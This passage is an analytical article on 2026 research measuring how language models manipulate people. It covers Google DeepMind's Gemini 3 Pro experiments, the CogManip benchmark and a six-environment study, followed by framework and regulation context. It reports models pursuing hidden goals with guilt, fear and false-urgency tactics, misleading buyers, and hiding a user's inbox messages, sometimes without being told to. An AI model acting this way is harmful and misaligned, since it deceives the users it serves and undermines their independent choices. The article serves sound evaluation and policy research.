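Researchers measure efficacy, which is how much manipulation changes people, and propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative methods. A model may manipulate often with little effect, or rarely but successfully.

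### 10,101 people and Gemini 3 Pro

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects and three countries. They recruited 3,749 people in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Across the three countries, 3,603 people discussed public policy, 3,309 finance and 3,189 health.

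Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, it was about a proposal such as allowing the police to use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they compared a fast-acting food supplement that had possible side effects with a milder one. The software then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups:

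- The control group read cards that mostly or entirely favoured one side, without any AI.
- Another group exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a model that had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to choose the risky fund. Its instructions forbade it to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- The remaining group talked to a model that had the same kind of hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

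Afterwards, participants gave their view again and decided whether to take each of two actions, one of which cost them money. In the policy experiments, they could agree to sign a petition and could donate some of a £3 bonus (or its local equivalent) to a campaign group.

The money seemed real to the participants, but their actions had no real consequences because Akbulut and colleagues had invented the campaign groups, the funds and the supplements. They told participants this at the end. They also stopped participants from leaving the browser window, so nobody could look up a campaign group and find that it didn't exist. The choices are better evidence of behaviour than a rating, but participants thought they could lose a few pounds at most.

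The table gives the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the study's published counts. "Strengthened" applies to people who started neutral or on the persuader's side and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. "Reversed" applies to people who started on the other side and crossed the midpoint.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
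| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: view reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: preference strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: preference reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
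| Health: preference reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios, which look larger. In finance, 316 people strengthened their preference after talking to the AI told to manipulate and 328 didn't. With the cards, 99 did and 489 didn't. The odds ratio is:

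(316 ÷ 328) ÷ (99 ÷ 489) = 4.76

In one group, 49 per cent of people strengthened their preference, compared with 17 per cent in the other, so the first group was 2.9 times as likely to do so. The odds ratio is higher, at 4.76, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.65 to 6.21.

AI changed beliefs more reliably than actions. Only two of the six actions, agreeing to sign a petition and investing the bonus, became significantly more common than with the cards. The petition result partly repeats the result for beliefs, because the software offered each person a petition that matched their final view and the researchers counted only signatures on the persuader's side. If more people end up on that side, more will sign even if the AI has made nobody more willing to act. Asking for a financial adviser is also an odd measure of harm, since a good adviser might undo the effects of a manipulative conversation.

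The cards were persuasive too, so the study measures how much AI adds to one-sided reading material. In the political persuasion experiments, by contrast, control groups saw no case for either side. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, strengthened the preferences of 58 per cent of people, compared with 17 per cent for the finance cards. The weak results in health therefore don't show that the AI failed to influence anyone. When the model had only a hidden goal, participants also rated its knowledge lower on health (2.8 out of 5) than on policy (4.3), and found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on medical subjects made it stick closely to its script.

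### Counting manipulative tactics

To measure propensity, the researchers looked for eight tactics, which they call cues:

- appealing to guilt
- appealing to fear
- turning people against another group
- making people doubt the sources around them
- making people doubt their own perception
- making false promises
- pressing people to conform
- inventing urgency or scarcity

A language model checked every reply in the policy conversations for manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies from the AI told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the AI that had only a hidden goal. If each reply had the same independent chance of containing a cue, 37 per cent of five-reply conversations with the second AI would contain at least one. A model with a goal can therefore manipulate people fairly often without being told to.

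These percentages depend on the judge, which was correct on about 95 per cent of the clear examples that university experts had labelled. Akbulut and colleagues then asked ordinary people to label harder cases, mostly replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. The judge agreed with these labels only 57 per cent of the time.

The disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the judge is wrong. Experts who reviewed a small sample of the harder cases agreed slightly more with the judge than with the ordinary people (0.15 versus −0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Both figures are so low that the hard cases may have no clear right answer. To decide whether a warning about facial recognition exaggerates the danger, for instance, a rater has to know how dangerous facial recognition is.

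### Do manipulative tactics work?

In the policy conversations, the AI told to manipulate used manipulative cues 3.4 times as often as the other AI, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between them. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses these cues doesn't reliably predict how well it manipulates people. If it did, developers could estimate a model's influence before release by counting cues in its replies, which is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people for an experiment.

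In finance and health, the AI told to manipulate did significantly better than the other AI at strengthening preferences, and in health it also did better at reversing them. These were the only three of the study's twelve comparisons in which explicit instructions made a significant difference, and all three measured beliefs rather than actions. The researchers didn't measure propensity in finance or health, because they had tested the judge only on policy conversations, so nobody knows whether the cues produced these differences. The other AI's instructions also forbade deception, which may have restricted its arguments in other ways.

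In policy conversations where the AI turned people against another group or made them doubt the sources around them, participants were more likely to change their beliefs in the direction it promoted. In conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, they were less likely to change their beliefs that way or take the action it promoted.

One explanation is that people resent fear and guilt trips. Another is that the AI uses them when someone is already resisting, so the resistance produces the cue. The researchers also tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so some findings are likely due to chance. To separate these explanations, they would have to assign single cues at random, for example by having otherwise identical models use or avoid guilt trips.

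Outcomes also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in fewer than half. For example, Indian participants were more likely to take the actions in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that a result from one region may not apply elsewhere, but these comparisons pooled the people who had talked to AI with those who had only read cards. They therefore show that answers differed by country, perhaps partly because participants saw different policies and funds. They do not show that AI had a larger effect in one country than in another.

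### A simulated victim who is told to waver

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on a simulated user instead of people. The benchmark has 1,000 everyday situations, such as choosing how to invest a pension or whether to buy a new watch. In each, OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the user and the model under test plays an assistant. After four rounds of conversation, GPT-4o scores the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, for a total of up to 150, and rates how well the user resisted from 0 to 1.

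Four models averaged more than 30 points: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. All four also rank highly on a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers, which suggests that more capable models may manipulate more. But GPT-5.4, which ranks second among the tested models on that leaderboard, scored lower for manipulation than all four. Yue and colleagues take this as a sign that, with safety training, a model can be more capable without being more manipulative.

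Each assistant in the benchmark receives a hidden goal, a description of the user's weaknesses, and an order never to mention the goal, so the results don't show how often models manipulate people spontaneously. Two of the three most common strategies were pretending to share the user's aims while pursuing others, and posing as neutral. Both are hard to avoid for an assistant that follows its instructions, so a high score may partly measure obedience.

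The judge's instructions also raise scores. Under them, a single unnecessary sentence of sympathy can be manipulation, and the judge should not give a zero lightly. The judge reads the assistant's written reasoning as well as its replies, so it can look for the intention that the trickery account requires. But a model that writes down a plan to "reassure the user" may score higher than one that sends the same message without a written plan.

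Yue and colleagues found a correlation of −0.89 between a model's manipulation score and the user's resistance, but this may not show that manipulation works. The same judge gave both scores after reading the same conversation, so heavy manipulation may have lowered the resistance score even when the user didn't give in. The simulated user, GPT-4o, also had instructions to waver with a probability of 30 to 60 per cent whenever the assistant exploited a weakness, so the correlation may show little more than that GPT-4o followed its instructions.

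Human ratings only moderately support the judge's scores. Fourteen people rated 1,680 of the conversations, with two people rating each one. They used the scale so differently that the researchers had to standardise each person's scores before comparing them with the judge's. The correlation was then 0.46, so the human scores account for about 21 per cent of the variation in the judge's.

Emotional appeals show why the simulation needs checking against people. In *CogManip*, the strategy most closely correlated with lower resistance was emotional blackmail, which includes frightening the user with terrible consequences. In the Google DeepMind study, appeals to fear were associated with less influence on real people. The findings don't directly contradict each other, because the subjects and definitions differ. Still, a developer who used *CogManip* to decide which tactics are most dangerous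 might focus on preventing ones that put real people off.

The benchmark is more useful for comparing how different instructions affect the same model. Yue and colleagues reran all 1,000 situations with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4, telling them either to respect the user's independence or to push for a particular result. DeepSeek scored 1.41 points lower for encouraging dependence and 1.03 lower for emotional blackmail when told to respect independence, and 0.70 and 0.36 higher, respectively, when told to push for a result. The simulated user's resistance to GPT-5.4 hardly changed with either instruction. Whatever the judge's absolute scores mean, the comparison suggests that a company using DeepSeek could reduce some kinds of manipulation by changing the model's instructions.

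### Six models in six environments

If some models are generally more manipulative than others, a model that manipulates a lot in one task should tend to do so in another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding tested this in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) by putting six models through 13,590 scenarios in six simulated environments. They scored the main results by fixed rules rather than a judge's opinion.

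In each environment, the researchers varied the instructions, from forbidding manipulation to explicitly allowing it. They also varied the incentive to manipulate and the difficulty, meaning how much the model needed manipulation to succeed.

| Environment | What the researchers counted | What changed it most |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | overstating how much one values a shared resource by more than 10 per cent | the penalty for overstating |
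| Debate | shifting simulated jurors towards a false claim | the jurors' initial beliefs |
| Village | keeping tokens instead of contributing to a common pool | instructions |
| Sales | misleading or false answers to a buyer | the quality of the product |
| Committee | privately overrating a favoured candidate | the quality of the candidates |
| Inbox | hiding messages on an unwelcome topic from the user | instructions |

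Zaman and colleagues explain the last column by distinguishing a model's statements about the world from its actions and commitments. Difficulty mattered most when the task rewarded distorting facts, as in sales, while instructions or penalties mattered most when it rewarded misleading commitments or actions, as in bargaining.

The researchers worked this out from the first five environments, then predicted that instructions would matter most in the inbox, where they turned out to matter six times as much as difficulty. The prediction is good evidence because it was registered in advance, but it covers only one new environment. Across the whole set, the gap between the two kinds of task wasn't statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the small number of environments (p = 0.106).

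### What a correlation of 0.055 means

To compare models across the first five environments, the researchers ranked them in each by how much they manipulated when the instructions allowed it. They then compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, rho. For six models without ties, the formula is:

rho = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ 35

Rho is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. Across the ten pairs of the five environments, rho averaged 0.055 and was negative for four pairs. The model that manipulated most in the debate, for example, manipulated least in sales. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept almost all its tokens in the village and gave its favoured committee candidate nearly the largest possible advantage, but only 19 per cent of its answers in sales were misleading or false.

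With a correlation this low, knowing which of two models is more manipulative in one environment would let you correctly predict which is more manipulative in another about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

Averaging several tests into a single manipulation score helps only slowly. Psychologists use the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate how reliable an average of k tests is when the typical correlation between them is r:

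reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With five tests and an average correlation of 0.055 between them, an overall score has a reliability of 0.23. Psychologists usually want at least 0.7, which would take about 40 tests if the added ones were as weakly related as these. Intelligence tests can produce a useful overall score from far fewer parts because people who do well on one part tend to do well on the others.

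The figure of 0.055 is uncertain because each correlation compares only six models. Two unrelated rankings of six models often have a rho as large as 0.45 or −0.45 by chance, so any single pair of environments is weak evidence. The average of ten pairs is more informative. It makes a strong general tendency to manipulate unlikely, at least among these models and under instructions that allow manipulation, but it doesn't rule out a weak one.

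Some of the environments may not measure manipulation at all, which would also lower the correlation. A model that keeps its tokens in the village is selfish, but it may not have misled anybody. The committee score comes from a private rating that the model gives before the discussion, so it shows bias before the model has tried to influence anyone. The debate score measures how well a model persuades, whereas the sales score measures how often it misleads. There is no strong reason to expect models to rank the same way on lying, selfishness, bias and persuasive skill.

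A single score can't justify calling one model more manipulative than another, whether manipulation varies by task or the environments measure different things. A score can still be informative about the task that produced it. A shop that wants an AI sales assistant should care how often the model misleads buyers about defective products, and shouldn't rely on a good result in bargaining instead.

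### How companies and regulators use such tests

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for handling severe risks from its most advanced models. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the manipulation level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. A company representative told Axios that the company's new tests for this risk included human participants.

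Version 3.1, published in April 2026, was still the latest that Google DeepMind listed in July. It keeps manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons such as biological ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a process with several steps:

1. The company runs "early warning" tests before it first releases a new frontier model.
2. If the results reach an alert threshold, experts assess how close the model is to the critical level.
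3. If the model has reached the level, the company may release it only after judging that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

An alert threshold can combine test results with expert opinion and other evidence, and according to the framework, its assessments often involve subjective judgement. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the company may also consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It could therefore reach different decisions about two models with the same test results. Version 3.1 added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for some other risks, but not for manipulation. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the manipulation level "exploratory".

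The company used earlier results from the study by Akbulut and colleagues in its safety reporting on Gemini 3 Pro. The AI told to manipulate is a reasonable stand-in for misuse, since anyone with access to a model can write such instructions. But the framework addresses large-scale harm, while the study measured small choices immediately after a single conversation. To infer large-scale harm from those choices, the company would have to estimate how many people a manipulator could reach, how long the effect would last and how much more people resist when the stakes are high. The study also didn't test a model that writes propaganda for somebody else to distribute.

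OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The revised framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through measures such as rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of influence operations.

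A campaign that manipulates people gradually may be easier to spot in actual use than in a laboratory. But investigators can find such a campaign only after it has started, and they may never see one that runs on a copy of an open model. A test before release could at least warn the company that a new model is much more manipulative than the last.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models should always assess. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI signed the code, so it has agreed to assess manipulation even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

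Akbulut and colleagues note that EU rules define harmful manipulation mainly by its results. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, for example, bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to participants, so no experiment can directly test whether a model meets this definition. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure much smaller effects, and argue that small harms to many people can add up to a large one. They also count manipulative tactics, because a developer can observe a model's behaviour before release and because an attempt at manipulation can do harm even if it fails.

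Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), although the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. With help from a reward model, Llama 3.1 8B was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in the *Science* experiments. It took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, less than a tenth of the threshold. A developer could therefore build a system as persuasive as a leading model of 2024 around a model below the compute threshold.
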